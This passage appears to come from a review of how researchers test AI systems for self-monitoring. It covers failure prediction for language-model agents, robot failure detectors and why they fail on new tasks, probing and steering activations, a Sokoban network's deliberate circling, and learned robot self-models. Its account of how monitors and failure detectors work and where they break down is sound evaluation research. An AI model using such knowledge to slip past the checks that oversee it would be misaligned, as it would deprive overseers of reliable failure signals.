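Of these comparisons, task difficulty has probably misled researchers most. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents on multi-step tasks, mostly software repair. In one example, an agent attempted two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run only by its task's failure rate has an area under the curve of 0.90 across these 20 runs. Within either task, it gives every run the same score, so its area under the curve is exactly 0.50.

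The area depends on how a predictor ranks pairs of one failed and one successful run. Some pairs come from the same task and others from different tasks, so

*A*(pooled) = *w* × *A*(within tasks) + (1 − *w*) × *A*(across tasks),

where *w* is the share of pairs from the same task. In the example, *w* is 18 pairs out of 100. In the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, it was never more than 0.07%. A pooled score from such data reveals almost nothing about whether a predictor can tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task.

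Their largest collection has 80,036 runs by three language models. "Within a task" here means the same model attempting the same task.

| Predictor | Area, all runs pooled | Area within a task |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own failure rate | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| The agent's visible behaviour in its first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| The agent's visible behaviour in its first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

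Internal activations did no better. For two other language models, which had each attempted 500 tasks ten times, the researchers trained linear probes on activations from up to the first ten turns. The average area within a task was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, the data ruled out an area of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker signal. The method worked, since a feature that contained the outcome scored 1.000 and shuffled labels scored close to 0.5. The activations also revealed how long a run had lasted and which software project it concerned. Three simple measures of length beat the probes on the pooled score, but scored 0.502 to 0.503 within a task.

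Length can also affect a score when researchers read the agent's behaviour a quarter of the way through each run, as some do, because nobody knows where that point is until the run has ended. One published predictor scored 0.630 at the quarter mark and 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of behaviour. The final length alone scored 0.614.

The formula applies to any system that attempts tasks of unequal difficulty, including robots, game programs and classifiers. The evaluator needs several runs of each task, including both successes and failures. If the system is a frozen network that uses no random numbers, the evaluator has to use varied starting positions or matched exemplars instead of repeated runs.

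The near-chance scores may not carry over, since they varied even among language models. The signal grew stronger later in a run, and in one collection of 17 models the area within a task was 0.832 for the weakest model but below 0.5 for the two strongest. A software mistake may also have no visible effect for a long time, while a robot's camera would show a dropped pot immediately.

### Failure detectors for robots

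Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Because these models output only movements, they cannot say how a task is going. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that reads the last layer of activations in such a network, and reports that when the robot was failing, the activations fell in the same region whatever the task. In one simulated run, the activations entered this region after the robot dropped a pot.

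In simulation, the developers compared their detector with several other signals. Each score below is an average over robot policies and task sets.

| Signal | Area, tasks used in training | Area, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely part of the command | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Spread among ten commands sampled for the same moment | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distance from stored activations of successful and failed runs | 0.81 | 0.74 |
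| Small network trained on activations | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Only two of the policies produce probabilities, and for one of them the probabilities were nearly useless, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.54 on new tasks. Sampling ten commands worked better but made one policy about 50% slower and made another take more than twice as long. The trained detector added less than 1% to the computing time.

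Differences in difficulty between tasks could have raised some of these averages. They probably had little effect on the detector's area of 0.85 in one set of simulations, because each type of robot there had only one new task. The developers also collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks on a real robot, so knowing the task would not help predict the outcome, and their detector had the highest score there too. But these scores use each run from start to finish. Activations that change after a pot has fallen may represent the fallen pot rather than the system's own state.

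Predictions made early in a run are therefore more informative. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used only the first quarter of each run and compared the *SAFE* detector with its own detector, which reads no activations. It receives the task description, the elapsed time, the size of the commands, and a measure of how much the robot has changed its plan. Three of the four policies in the table below plan several movements ahead and replan before finishing them, so successive plans overlap. For these policies, the measure is the average squared difference between successive plans where they overlap. OpenVLA outputs only one movement at a time, so the measure compares each command with the previous one.

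| Robot policy, new tasks | Detector that reads commands | *SAFE* detector |
|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OpenVLA | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| GR00T | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| π₀.₅ | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The two detectors performed about equally well on tasks from training. Huang and colleagues suggest that activations mix the scene's appearance with the robot's behaviour, so a small probe learns the scenes it trained on. However, if failed runs last longer than successful ones, a quarter of a failed run is also longer, which could help either detector.

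A detector outside the network did better than the probe, which weakens the case for taking a successful probe as evidence of private information. But the detector uses information that an onlooker would lack. Except with OpenVLA, each plan includes movements that the robot never makes, so somebody watching the arm could not see all the changes. A robot that keeps revising its plan resembles the dolphin that wavered between paddles, except that some of the robot's wavering is hidden. The task description also mattered. For tasks that involved opening doors and drawers, replacing the description with that of an unrelated task lowered the area from 0.83 to 0.49.

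Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold by running the detector on successful runs and recording the highest score in each. With 99 such runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest of the 99 scores, and a new successful run has at most a 10% chance of setting off the alarm. This guarantee holds only if the new runs come from the same conditions as the old ones.

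Failure detectors often do not carry over well to new tasks or conditions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested the *SAFE* detector on a robot arm. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on failed and successful runs, was 99.2% on tasks from training and 79.7% on new ones. A method that learns which moments of a run indicate failure raised balanced accuracy on new tasks by 11.7 points. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the *SAFE* detector on a real robot with new objects, clutter and different lighting. With one policy, the detector had an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught, of 0.41. Raising the alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. Adding deliberately altered scenes and instructions to the detector's training and calibration raised its score to 0.54, still lower than raising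 the alarm every time.

Huang and colleagues' own detector also performed poorly outside simulation. On 24 trials of a humanoid robot picking up a pear or a milk carton, it was right 11 times and the *SAFE* detector 5 times, compared with about 12 expected from random guessing.

None of these policies used the detectors' scores to choose movements. Engineers added the detectors afterwards, and the information the detectors picked up may not have affected what the robots did.

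### Silencing and steering the signal

To find out whether a system uses a signal, an evaluator has to change the signal and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Neuroscientists have recorded such signals in rats and then interfered with them. In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008) used an odour task of the kind Proust cites and made some choices harder by moving the odour closer to the category boundary. They found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex whose firing correlated with confidence in the choice. Medical Xpress (2008) reports that the rats also abandoned uncertain trials more often than others.

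A later experiment, which Webb and colleagues cite, temporarily silenced the same area. Rats showed their confidence by how long they waited for a reward. With the area silenced, they chose as accurately as before, but their waiting times no longer reflected their confidence properly. This is stronger evidence than a recording because it shows that the waiting behaviour depends on activity that the choice does not need. That activity may represent expected reward rather than confidence. Song and colleagues compare the orbitofrontal cortex to their value network, which predicts reward, and a rat whose expectation of reward was disturbed would also wait for the wrong length of time.

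Silencing works less well where the same cells carry both the choice and the confidence. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes recordings from monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots and could sometimes take a sure bet. Neurons in an area called LIP fired faster as evidence built up for one answer, and when the monkey took the sure bet, they fired at a rate between those for the two answers. Units in Song and colleagues' network and in Webb and colleagues' network behave the same way. Removing such units would damage the answers as well as the confidence. Unlike in the rats, confidence did not suffer selectively when Webb and colleagues damaged the layer that both outputs read.

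An evaluator can avoid this by changing a direction in the activations instead of removing units. Let **h** be the activations on a trial and **w** the probe's direction, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards failure:

1. On trials that the agent would normally accept, replace **h** with **h** + *c***w** and let the trial continue. Use several values of *c*.
2. Check that the agent declines more often as *c* increases.
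3. Make copies of the agent answer, and check that their accuracy stays the same.
4. Repeat with random directions of the same length, as Allchin does. These should have little effect.
5. Remove the signal by replacing **h** with **h** − (**h**·**w**)**w**, and check whether declines still separate correct answers from errors.

If changing activations along the probe's direction affects whether the agent declines, but changing them along random directions does not, the agent uses something that lies along the probe's direction. If neither change has an effect, the agent may be using a different signal that usually occurs with the one the probe found.

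A network's confidence can become unreliable while its answers stay fairly accurate, even if it has no separate monitor to break. Webb and colleagues' networks took both answers and confidence from a shared quantity. When the researchers shrank the first layer's activations to a hundredth of their size, the networks still classified images fairly well, but their confidence no longer separated correct answers from errors. Shrinking can preserve which side of a boundary a percept is on while making its distance from the boundary useless as a guide to confidence. Adding noise to the first layer made the networks less accurate and more confident, the opposite of what a working monitor should produce. The agent with a fixed band showed the same pattern.

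Steering has a similar weakness. In these networks, confidence was normally about equal to the strength of the evidence. Raising one without the other creates a combination the network never encountered in training, and its response may be poor evidence of how it normally works. The evaluator should therefore keep *c* small enough that the changed activations stay within the range seen on ordinary trials.

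A more demanding test uses two tasks. The evaluator uses a probe to find the direction on one task, such as judging moving dots, and then shifts the activations along that direction while the agent does another, such as comparing tones. A weak belief about the dots should not affect the tone task. If the agent still declines more tone trials and its forced answers stay as accurate as before, the direction probably represents something more general than evidence about either stimulus.

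## Comparing behaviour and probes in a Sokoban-playing network

A neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban sometimes walks in a circle before it pushes a box. Researchers have studied this behaviour by counting the circles and by reading and changing the network's internal plans. Few other game-playing systems offer both kinds of evidence about the same behaviour.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner without a target stays there and the level is lost. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The network received a reward of 10 for solving a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for pushing a box off a target and −0.1 for every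 step. After two billion training steps, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set labelled "medium".

Guez and colleagues designed this type of network in 2019. It has three recurrent layers that run three times for each move. It outputs a direction to walk in, with no option to stand still, and an estimate of future reward. It has no built-in simulator of the game.

### Walking in circles

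A circle here is a series of steps that ends where it began without the agent touching a box. It changes nothing on the board, and the agent loses 0.1 reward per step. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 circles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps of a level.

The researchers can also give the network time without letting it walk, by showing it the same board again and discarding the move it chooses. Its activations continue to change during this step, which they call a thinking step. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. In another experiment, when the network was about to walk a circle, they instead gave it as many thinking steps as the circle had moves. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path it had originally taken after the circle for at least 30 steps, which is as long as a typical solution.

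They also trained new versions of the network that could stand still. The penalty for walking was 0.1 per step, as before, while the penalty for standing still was between 0.05 and 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the network stood still instead of circling. The total number of steps spent circling or standing still stayed about the same.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that most of the circles are deliberate and a minority are accidental. The experiments show that circling gives the network time it can use. But reward training could produce this habit without giving the network any information about its own plans. Stepping away and back loses 0.2 in reward. Ignoring training's discount on later rewards, this raises the expected total if it increases the chance of earning the 10 for solving a level by more than two percentage points.

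The circles are useful to an evaluator because using them requires no retraining of the network. Unlike KataGo, the Sokoban network already has a behaviour that delays a decision and carries a known penalty, much as an ape can bend down to check a tube before choosing.

The network does not always delay when it should. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, so it fails some levels at its own pace but solves them with more time. On these levels, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early. On one, it pushed a box one square to the right and then found no way to place a second box without blocking a third. With six thinking steps, it placed the boxes in a workable order.

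The evaluator can score the network directly by running every level with and without thinking steps, picking out the levels it solves only with them, and checking whether the network circles more on those levels than on others of similar difficulty. The comparison should also include levels where extra time does harm, since the network solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more.

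### Plans at the start of a circle

Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's activations to find out what it was planning. The box-direction probe predicts, for each square, which way the agent will next push a box from there, if at all. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines false alarms and misses into one measure. The probe was right about at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance.

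They compared steps in circles with steps at the same point in other levels, where the agent was not circling.

| Hard levels | Steps in circles | Matched steps |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the plan (for circles, at the start) | 51% | 68% |
| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The network therefore tends to circle when the plan in its activations poorly predicts its eventual actions. This is the strongest link between circling and the network's internal state, but it has two weaknesses as evidence of self-monitoring.

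F1 compares the plan with moves the agent has not yet made, so only the researchers, who have the finished game, can calculate it. An F1 of 51% shows that the plan was not ready, but not that anything in the network detected this. Subias and colleagues describe the same difficulty in studying animals. The psychologist Perner described it as the difference between being in a state and knowing that one is in it.

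The other weakness is that the researchers matched steps by time but not by the difficulty of the level. A hard layout could cause both a poor plan and a circle. The faster improvement during circles is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse plan has more room to improve. The plans were 49 points short of a perfect score at the start of circles and 32 points short at matched steps, and in both cases they closed about 2% of the gap per step. The network does the same amount of computation on every step, whether or not it is circling, so a circle only delays the next push until the network has done more computation.

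Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a probe to tell whether the agent was in the middle of a circle. Its F1 was 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, and they take this to suggest that the network does not represent being in a circle. The test was not sensitive, because they left the first five steps of each level out of the probes' training data, and most circles begin in those steps. A network could also represent that its plan is unready without representing that it is walking in a circle.

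### Which representations steer the network

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network uses the information that four probes read from its activations. They altered the activations until a probe's output changed, then checked whether the agent acted accordingly. The "best case" below counts an intervention as a success if the agent could be turned towards any of the other three directions without obviously trapping a box.

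| What the probe predicts | F1 | Actions steered, average | Actions steered, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86% | 49% | 83% |
| Which box moves next | 74% | 6% | 15% |
| Direction of the agent | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Which target gets a box next | 54% | 5% | 13% |

The probes for the next box and for the agent's direction both predict well, but steering with them changes the network's behaviour very little. An evaluator who looked only at the F1 scores would have concluded that the network uses all of this information in its choices.

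Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) got a very different result for the agent's direction in a parallel study, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained their own network of the same design and probed it for two similar quantities: the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. They then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. In each level, they edited the network's activations to erase the short route and suggest the start of the long one.

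| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same edit, random direction | Box takes the long route | Same edit, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Edits to the agent's direction steered Bush and colleagues' network at least 90% of the time and Taufeeque and colleagues' network 7% of the time. The levels probably account for much of the difference. Bush and colleagues chose levels that could be solved by either a short route or a longer one, and at every step they repeated the edit that erased the short route. Taufeeque and colleagues tested ordinary difficult levels, where the agent is often pushing a box and the box's route determines where the agent has to walk. When an edit has no effect, the evaluator should therefore check whether the representation could have affected the agent's behaviour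 in the situations tested.

Bush and colleagues also followed their network through its first 50 million training steps. When the probes could read a better plan from a version of the network, that version also gained more from five thinking steps. This is what one would expect if the network uses the extra time to improve its plan.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later looked for the plan without probes by inspecting the network's 96 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the board. They found that 59 of them hold the plan. In a channel for "right", for example, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move right from there. Directly changing these channels steered 86% of actions for boxes and 53% for the agent, compared with at best 83% and 21% using the probes. They attribute the gap to the probes also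 giving weight to channels that merely vary along with the plan.

### Unready plan or no strong move

The network's circling could have at least three causes. The network might have a signal that its plan is not ready, which makes it delay. It might have no such signal and circle because it does not favour any move strongly enough. Or it might have learned to circle during the first few steps on certain kinds of board.

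The last explanation is hard to dismiss. Thinking steps remove most early circles without changing the board, so circling cannot be a fixed reaction to how the board looks. But thinking steps also take time, which a recurrent network can track. A habit of circling early on difficult-looking boards would therefore fade after six thinking steps whether or not the plan had improved.

The explanation that no move is strong enough is the response-competition argument from animal research. Researchers can observe this competition directly in the Sokoban network. In their later study, Taufeeque and colleagues found connections through which the strongest direction on a square suppresses the others. They built a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When they deleted the connections between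 the two directions, both routes stayed active.

If the agent has not yet settled on a direction, it may favour one on one step and the opposite on the next, so that it steps right, then left, and ends up where it started. Something similar happened in another level, with one box and two equally good paths. The agent walked three steps to the right, came back, and went left. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations on the first step to strengthen the agent's preference for either path, it took that path without the detour.

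If this explanation is right, there must be a reason why an undecided network walks in circles instead of pushing a box at random. In the steering experiments, edits to a box's direction often failed when the push would have trapped the box, so the network seems to suppress such pushes strongly. That leaves harmless moves, and indecision among them looks like caution. The network also circles until time runs out once it has made a level unsolvable. More time is useless at that point, but the network could still be undecided because no move is worth much.

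The experiment with standing still does not show whether the network has a signal that it is not ready to act. A network with such a signal would wait in whichever way lost the least reward, but a network without one would also stand still, because reward training would make that the default whenever the network does not strongly favour another move.

Animal researchers reached a similar impasse over how to interpret wavering. The dolphin that judged tones often wavered just before it used the escape paddle. Hampton argues that wavering can be "an unmediated result of not knowing how to respond", without the animal being aware that it doesn't know. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* reports on three chimpanzees that had learned a sequence of five pictures and then had to pick the earlier of two. They seldom chose wrongly, but they wavered on 33% of 690 trials,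 and more often when the two pictures were close together or late in the sequence. The researchers treat wavering as a sensitive measure of competition between responses, not as the chimpanzees' judgement about that competition.

Wavering can still influence a judgement. The chimpanzee researchers describe an experiment in which electrodes picked up slight muscle activity in the hand that people would have used to give the wrong answer. On those trials, people's sense of having nearly made a mistake was more closely related to how long they had taken. For the Sokoban network, the corresponding question is whether anything inside it detects the competition between moves and uses that information. If the competition simply runs until one move wins, the delay occurs because the plan isn't ready, without any part of the network monitoring the plan.

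### Changing the plan but not the board

The deciding test is to change the plan in the network's activations while the board and the number of steps taken stay the same, and to count the circles. The interventions above measured which way the agent or a box went. The level with two equal paths comes closest, but there the edit strengthened the next move, which every account except a learned habit predicts will end the wavering. A better test has to separate the strength of the next move from the state of the rest of the plan:

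1. Collect boards on which the network circles early and boards on which it does not, and save its activations at the start.
2. On boards where it circles, run a copy for six thinking steps. Transfer the finished plan from the copy's 59 plan channels into the original, leaving the other 37 channels alone.
3. On boards where it does not circle, weaken the next move but keep the rest of the route.
4. On the same boards, erase the part of the route nearest the target but keep the next move at full strength.
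5. Make edits of the same size to the other 37 channels as a control.

| Edit | Unreadiness signal | No strong move | Habit tied to board and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer the finished plan | fewer circles | fewer circles | no change |
| Weaken only the next move | little change | more circles | no change |
| Erase only the far end of the route | more circles | no change | no change |

Erasing the far end is the most informative edit and the hardest to do without side effects. The network builds routes outwards from both the boxes and the targets, and when a route hits a wall, negative values travel back along it and weaken its earlier steps. Damage near the target could weaken the next move within a step or two, and then every account except habit would predict more circles. To prevent this, the evaluator has to reset the next move to its original strength each time the layers run.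 The evaluator also has to repeat the edit on every step, because the network tends to repair a bad plan as soon as the interference stops.

If the agent does circle more when only the far end of the route is missing, then information about the whole route affects its choice of the next step. That would count as monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's sense. Carruthers could still reply that the information is about the warehouse: no open route leads from this box to that target. Unsolvable levels could help test this reply, because they have no route, whereas at the start of a hard level the network has not found one yet. If the same internal signal drives the circling in both cases, it does not distinguish a fact about the board from a fact about the network's own progress.

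A behavioural version is also possible. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* describes a memory experiment in which the test pictures did not respond to touch until the monkey had accepted the test, so choosing an answer could not compete with declining. The Sokoban network could similarly be made to choose between "think" and "move" on every step, and to choose a direction only after choosing "move". This would require retraining, and rival directions might still compete inside the network before it chose between thinking and moving.

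### Opt-out tests and probes compared

The Sokoban studies used hesitation where other experiments use a decline option, but the comparison with probes is much the same.

| | Opt-out or hesitation test | Probe | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Running the system, and usually retraining it to decline | Reading activations over many runs with known outcomes | Changing activations during a run |
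| What a positive result shows | Choices vary with accuracy | Information about errors is present | Choices depend on what was changed |
| What it can miss | A signal that training never connected to the choice | A signal in another layer, at another time or in a form the probe cannot read | A signal that has no influence in the situations tested |
| Typical false positive | Learned avoidance or response competition | Task difficulty or elapsed time, read as a signal of error | A reaction to activations unlike any in training |

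When a system declines the right trials but a probe finds nothing, the evaluator should doubt the probe first. In a frozen network that uses no random numbers, something in the activations must produce the declines. The evaluator may have applied the probe in the wrong place or at the wrong time, as with the one trained to detect circles. The declines may also depend on a visible feature of the stimulus, in which case a probe for that feature should succeed even though the probe for errors failed.

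The opposite disagreement, in which a probe predicts errors but the system does not decline, is probably more common, since most systems were never trained to decline. The information is then available but does not affect whether the system declines. Before calling the information unused, the evaluator should check that declining would have been the better choice and that the information does not influence other behaviour, such as how long the system searches or hesitates.

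A probe and an opt-out test can also agree and still both mislead. If hard boards lead to both poor plans and delays, the probe will predict the delays even if poor plans and delays don't cause each other. Only an intervention can rule this out, and a failed intervention must be interpreted as carefully as a failed probe, as the figures of 7% and 90% or more for the agent's direction show.

Many evaluators cannot access a network's activations because the developer keeps the weights private. They can still vary the stimuli, payoffs and time allowed, and these experiments can rule out a fixed reaction to the board. But the experiments cannot separate a weak next move from an unfinished plan, because almost any change an outsider makes to one also affects the other.

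## Testing for self-models in game agents and robots

Opt-out tests and failure probes check for a signal of likely error. A self-model can also represent the length of a robot's arm, an agent's position in a room or the last message it sent, and each of these needs its own test.

| Self-model of | What to change | What to keep the same | Expected if the system uses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its body | The length of a limb, or whether a motor works | The room and the task | It predicts the new shape and plans movements to suit |
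| Its position | Where the agent is, or where its activations place it | The map and the goal | It takes the route from the new position |
| Its own signals | The copy of its message that comes back to it | Everyone else's messages | It reacts to the change, but not to the same change in another's message |
| Its own competence | How well it does the task, for instance by adding noise to its memory | The stimulus | It declines more often |

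All four tests change the system and leave its environment unchanged. The evaluator should also change the environment and leave the system unchanged, because either change can produce the same single failure. Suppose an engineer shortens the last link of a robot arm by 10 cm. Every reach now ends 10 cm short in the direction of that link. If somebody instead moves one target by 10 cm, the robot misses only that target. Several reaches in different poses can therefore distinguish the two cases. A robot that revises its body model after both changes has not distinguished a change in its body from a change in its environment.

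The significance of a positive result depends on how the system got its self-model. If engineers built in a component for it, evaluators still need to test whether it is accurate and whether the rest of the system uses it. If they trained an ordinary network to predict something about itself, success shows that the network can represent that information. A self-model may also arise unplanned while a network learns some other task. This would reveal the most about what ordinary training produces, but because nobody specified what the structure represents, evaluators have to show that it represents the system itself.

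### Robots that model their own bodies

In 2006, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson published results from an early robot of this type, a four-legged machine they built in the shape of a starfish. According to *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013), the robot had a model of its own body. When the model's predictions did not match the robot's measurements, a program ran two loops. One chose the next movement to try, and the other searched for the body models that best predicted the outcomes. The program then used the updated model to learn a new behaviour, such as a new way to walk after the robot lost a leg.

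Comparing the self-model's predictions with measurements is a form of monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense, because a mismatch indicates how good the self-model is and triggers a correction. But the engineers specified both the comparison and the response to it, so the result shows that such a loop works but doesn't show that robots tend to develop one.

Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, had a robot learn the shape of its whole body. A robot arm moved at random while five depth cameras, which measure distance, recorded where its surface was. The researchers made 7,888 recordings over roughly 17 and a half hours and used most of them to train a network. Given a set of joint angles and a point in space, the network estimates how far the point is from the robot's surface. A program can query many points to draw the arm in poses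 the arm has never taken.

The model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In simulation, the researchers combined it with a standard planning method and set 100 tasks in which the arm had to touch a ball without hitting a block. The planner produced 95 paths that the model predicted would avoid collisions, and 92 of them did.

The researchers then altered the real arm in two ways. They unplugged one motor, which left its joint stuck at 90 degrees, and in another test they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The system dealt with each change in three steps:

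1. Detection: it compared the shape that the model predicted with the shape that the cameras recorded. A large rise in the error meant that something had changed.
2. Identification: it searched for the joint angles at which the model's shape best matched the recorded one. If one of these angles kept disagreeing with the command sent to the motor, that motor was broken. If all the angles agreed with the commands, the body had changed shape.
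3. Recovery: it continued training the model on new recordings. The model needed 50 of them, and the training took about eight minutes on one graphics processor.

Making 50 eight-second recordings takes about seven minutes. This is a strong result for adjusting to a changed body, but the identification step allows for only two faults, both in the robot. If somebody knocked a camera out of place, the error would also rise, and the system might well report a change in its body. Moving a camera on purpose would be a good control.

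*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; journal version 2025) replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. The network predicts which points in space the arm occupies and which of those the camera can see. A program turns the predictions into a silhouette, and training reduces the difference between this silhouette and the one in the video. The researchers used 10,000 images for training and validation and 2,000 for testing. When they replaced part of the arm with a bent piece, the predictions no longer matched the video. They retrained the network with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images, and its predictions came to fit the bent arm.

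Hu and colleagues measured recovery by comparing predicted and real silhouettes, which shows that the model adjusted but not that the arm moved better. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) tested movement too. A four-legged robot carried a camera aimed at the ground, and its self-model predicted how motor commands would move it. The researchers replaced its right hind leg with a damaged one. With the old model still in control, the robot moved differently when it was supposed to go forward. They then retrained the model on new commands and images, using changes in the camera's view to measure how the robot actually moved, and used the updated model to drive the damaged robot forward.

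Engineers designed all these body models, although the robots learned the details from data. None of the models represents the robot's competence. Just after damage, a robot with an outdated body model would plan its reaches as before and miss. If it also used its prediction error, it could decline difficult reaches until it had relearned its shape. Chen and colleagues' system already calculates that error, so an evaluator could let the robot decline reaches when the error is high and test whether it then fails less often.

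### What a robot mirror test shows

In the usual mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal's face where the animal can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal then touches the mark on its own face, psychologists take this as a sign that it recognises itself. Hu and colleagues note that only a few species, such as humans, chimpanzees and orangutans, can recognise themselves, and that most primates continue to react to their reflection as if it were another individual.

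The researchers compare their method to a person learning from a mirror, but their robot never had to recognise itself. They painted the arm black and blue and placed it against a plain background. A program cut the arm out of each picture by its colour, so the network's training images contained nothing else. The experiment shows that a robot can learn its shape from an outside view.

A robot could pass the mark test without a self-model. An engineer could program it to reach for the place on its head that corresponds to a red spot in the mirror, or train it with rewards until it did so. A pass would be more informative if the robot had never trained with marks or mirrors, but there is a better test of whether it can recognize itself.

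The evaluator shows the robot three videos: a live view of itself, a recording of itself from another day, and a live view of an identical robot making different movements. All three look alike, so the robot can identify the live view of itself only by comparing the movements on screen with the commands it is sending to its motors. Success would show that it can relate its own signals to their visible effects. It would not show whether the robot can detect when it is likely to be wrong, so a mirror test cannot replace an opt-out test.

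### A body model that nobody designed

Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, looked for a self-model in robot controllers that had no component for one. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, to wiggle by turning on the spot, and to bob up and down, repeatedly in that order. They reasoned that whatever stays the same in the controller while the tasks change might represent the robot itself.

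Researchers fed the same set of situations to a robot's controller after each stage of training and grouped neurons that tended to be active together. They called the largest group in each layer the "self" and scored how much each group changed between behaviours. Over ten training runs, the self group was on average 16.9 percentage points more stable than the remaining neurons. In robots that trained only on walking, the largest group stayed small, and in the first layer it was hardly more stable than the rest.

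The researchers also interfered with the groups while the robot learned a new behaviour. The robot performed better when they froze the connections into neurons in the self group than when they froze those into the same number of other neurons. Resetting neurons in the self group hurt performance more than resetting others. When they resampled their data, the first effect appeared in 92.7% of the samples and the second in 91.3%. Both appeared in more than 99% when they compared ranks instead of raw rewards. A six-legged robot and a robot arm had similarly stable groups.

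This group of neurons is therefore stable and useful, but the experiment does not show that it represents the body. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues argue that only the agent itself is common to every task. In their simulation, however, the flat floor, friction and gravity were also the same in all of the walking robot's tasks. Neurons that represented the floor, or did some early processing useful for any movement, could be just as stable.

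A test for a body model needs to change the body and keep the task the same, but this experiment does the reverse. An evaluator could lengthen the robot's legs and let the controller adapt to the same three tasks, then restore the legs and make the floor slippery instead. If the stable group represents the body, it should change more with the longer legs than with the slippery floor. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues leave damaged joints and altered bodies to future work.

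### Where a game agent is

*Probing for consciousness in machines* (Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) studied game agents that, like the four-legged robot, had no component for a self-model. The agents explored rooms of 15 by 15 squares in the computer game NetHack, earning 1 point for reaching a staircase and losing 0.001 for each step. The researchers then trained probes on 200,000 samples of each agent's activations to predict the agent's row and column, and tested the probes on another 30,000 samples.

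In the first experiment, the agent had no memory and saw the whole map. One room was unlit and had monsters and hidden traps that teleported the agent to a random square. There, probes predicted each coordinate correctly 25 to 35% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. In a room with traps alone, accuracy was 8 to 9%. Because the agent's position was part of the input, even the higher figures might reflect what was on the screen.

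The researchers then gave the agents a memory and let them see only the squares around them. They also left out positions from which an agent could see the outer wall. In the middle of the room, an agent's view alone no longer determined its position, so any information about position had to come partly from memory. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe for each coordinate.

| Agent's view | Chance | Plain room | Monsters | Teleport traps | Monsters and traps, unlit |
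|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 squares | 9.1% | 37.4% | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.4% |
| 3 by 3 squares | 7.7% | 59.7% | 54.7% | 36.3% | 30.4% |

These probes had three layers, but single-layer probes were at most about eight percentage points less accurate, so the probes themselves did not have to compute much. The baseline is less convincing, because the chance level of 9.1% assumes that the agent is equally likely to be in any of 11 rows, and the researchers report no comparison with guessing the most common row or with an untrained network. The accuracies are probably too high for these alternatives to explain them entirely.

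The differences between rooms are harder to interpret. In the plain room, accuracy was higher when the agent saw less. This may mean that a narrow view forces an agent to keep better track of its position, or only that the two agents differed by chance. Immertreu and colleagues trained the probes ten times in each setting, which does not measure how much agents vary.

The larger objection is that an agent can locate its avatar without monitoring its own cognition. A chess program must represent its own king's position, and nobody takes this as evidence that it monitors its thinking. For the NetHack agent, its own position is a fact about the room, much like a monster's position. Immertreu and colleagues accept that they have not separated a self-model from a world model, and mostly describe their finding as a world model. They suggest giving future agents internal variables to track, such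 as remaining health.

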